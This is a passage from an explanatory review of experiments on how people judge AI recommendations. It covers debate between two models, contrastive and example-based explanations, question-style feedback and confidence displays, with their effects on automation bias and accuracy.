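There is only weak evidence that that pattern reflects people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but they found no significant effect (p = 0.48).

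A general reduction in how far people moved towards the model's answers could still have helped mainly where the model was wrong. For example, if someone initially gives the model's answer a 25% chance and the odds rise by a factor of 5, the chance becomes about 62% and she switches. If the odds rise by a factor of 2.9, it becomes 49% and she keeps her own answer. Across both groups, people already moved less towards wrong answers (the odds typically rose by a factor of 2.2) than towards right ones (a factor of 4.5). Reducing both by the same proportion could therefore leave more people below 50% when the model was wrong, while most stayed above 50% when it was right.

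The worse Brier score also suggests that people became more doubtful. In a simple version of the score, someone who gives every answer from this model a 75% chance of being correct scores 0.19, and someone who gives each a 55% chance scores 0.23, although both choose the same answers. Two-sided arguments may reduce automation bias but make people too unsure of a system that is usually right.

People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. These people did check the model, but their checking depended on the model contradicting itself, so it would fail with a model whose errors were consistent.

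Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning strategy became more accurate. The incentive made no significant difference to their answers, and nobody earned the bonus.

### Research after seeing the model's answer

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read the model's answer and its argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using generative AI. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that the model had written for checking its answer.

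People who received the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the lists did significantly worse. In the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer and let people research for longer, the groups did not differ significantly. Experts thought that only about 40% of the model's questions were likely to help a non-expert.

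Participants were more confident in the model's answers after doing research than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have found support for some claim in the model's argument and counted it as support for the conclusion. For example, an argument about a contract could contain a correct definition of an offer but a wrong application of the rule. A participant who looked up the definition would confirm it without finding the error.

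Another explanation is that the questions that misled the model also had misleading search results. People who hadn't seen the model's answer might then have become more confident in the same wrong answer. A direct test would have people research the same questions after seeing the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to work without AI. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the other participants, but two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Because the group was so small, this is only weak evidence that seeing the answers may have lowered some people's scores.

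Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The original success may have come from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

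### Two AI systems argue before a biased judge

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Unlike Recchia and colleagues' participants, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly, so she has no recommendation to anchor on. Debate should also reduce confirmation bias, because the judge has to read a case against her own view.

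In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited judges with prior beliefs about ten scientific and technological subjects. About half held a correct general belief and half a false one. For example, someone who falsely believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

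Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. It argued for the right and wrong statements equally often.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI systems debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

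The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. The single adviser made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

However, the debate judges started below 50%, so a judge who gave up her prior belief and guessed would also have improved on average. Guessing could account for about 9 of the 16 points gained. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 at the end, which is not significantly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores in the two conditions could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that debate weakened false beliefs, but it gives less support to the claim that judges could tell which side was right.

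The judges' confidence is some further evidence that they could. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Judges who were only guessing would have no reason to be more confident when they were right.

Combining judges' votes also helped. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

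Prior beliefs may still limit who benefits. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics. If the sceptics' beliefs were wrong more often, they had more errors to correct and still improved less, which would be consistent with confirmation bias.

Debate can also make a settled question look open, because each side gets equal space however strong or weak its evidence is. If the photograph clearly shows a melanoma, a persuasive argument for keratosis can only mislead the doctor.

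### A contrast with the answer the person probably has in mind

An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. Our doctor may accept that the blue-grey area suggests melanoma and still wonder why the waxy surface doesn't rule it out. An explanation that addresses this reasoning should make it harder for her to keep a wrong first answer.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted more muscle and flexibility and liked indoor group activities. The AI suggested Pilates, while laypeople tended to choose resistance training.

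To build its explanation, the system used one model to choose the AI's answer and another, trained on laypeople's earlier choices, to predict the most likely human answer. It then compared the two answers on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the points on which they differed. A language model turned these points into prose. According to the explanation for Natalie, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

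Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Design used in the middle 14 questions | Later score without AI |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown after they chose | 43% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
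| Reasons for the recommendation only | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted answer than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), and they were no less accurate while using the AI. But the eight-point difference was less than half a question on a five-question test, which people took straight after the practice. The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable because the researchers excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20%.

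People did not learn significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with their own than from ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less in control than when the AI's answer was contrasted with the one they were predicted to give. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, since an AI that criticises every choice can seem to be micromanaging.

Miller objects to contrastive explanations because they still support the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong, the explanation rebuts the reasons that might have led the person to reject its answer. This problem was particularly difficult in the exercise experiment. The AI was right on about 71% of questions, and when it was wrong, it suggested the most popular wrong human answer and contrasted it with the next most popular wrong one, without mentioning the right answer. Many people would already have been inclined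 towards the AI's mistake, which makes false confirmation likely.

### Similar cases and questions

Past cases can correct a doctor's impression of how often similar spots turn out to be melanoma, and they let her judge for herself whether those cases are comparable to hers. Valerie Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, examples and highlighted features, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023). Participants thought aloud during two prediction tasks. Highlighted features increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. Participants who saw examples made better decisions than those who saw highlighted features, apparently because the examples helped them notice when a prediction was unreliable.

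Examples protect people only if they reveal the AI's errors. In the bird experiment described earlier, experts were more likely to give up a correct answer when the example photographs fitted the AI's wrong answer. Examples can also mislead when they come from a library whose mix of cases differs from the user's. If melanomas make up half of a hospital's image library but only a tenth of the spots a family doctor sees, showing her five similar photographs, four of them melanomas, will exaggerate her patient's risk.

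A question gives the doctor no conclusion to accept, so it should reduce automation bias and the tendency to accept an answer merely because it comes with reasons. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation, and others the same information phrased as a question. Questions made people significantly better at recognising flawed statements than explanations or no feedback did.

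But the AI in that experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show whether questions protect people when the AI is wrong. A question can also imply an answer. The doctor who reads "what explains the blue-grey area?" will probably guess that the system has detected signs of melanoma. If the area is only a reflection from the camera flash, the question may lead her to try to explain something that isn't there.

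### Saying how sure the system is

Stating an AI's uncertainty should reduce automation bias by showing people which recommendations most need checking. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) discusses a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted others' incomes with an AI's help. Stating the model's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A chart of the features behind each prediction was less effective, although in principle people could have estimated the model's confidence by adding up the bars.

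Neither display made people significantly more accurate. The researchers attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases difficult. Suppose both are right 90% of the time on easy cases and 55% of the time on hard ones. A person who sees a low confidence figure is right to distrust the model, but her own answer is no more likely to be right. She would benefit only if she could get more information or ask someone with different knowledge.

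People may do better if they can see what the model's confidence depends on. In another experiment that Dorsch and Moll discuss, Le and colleagues (2022) showed participants how the model's confidence would change if a fact about the case were different, such as a person being divorced rather than married. Participants were more accurate than with no explanation, but they also switched to the AI's answer more often, so they may just have been following a good model more.

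Confidence figures can also become anchors, and they mislead if the model is overconfident. But for some decisions, a probability is more useful than a recommendation. A doctor should probably order a biopsy whether the chance of melanoma is 65% or 20%, because missing a cancer is much worse than removing a harmless growth. A display that gave only the most likely diagnosis would show "melanoma" at 65% but could show "keratosis" at 20%.
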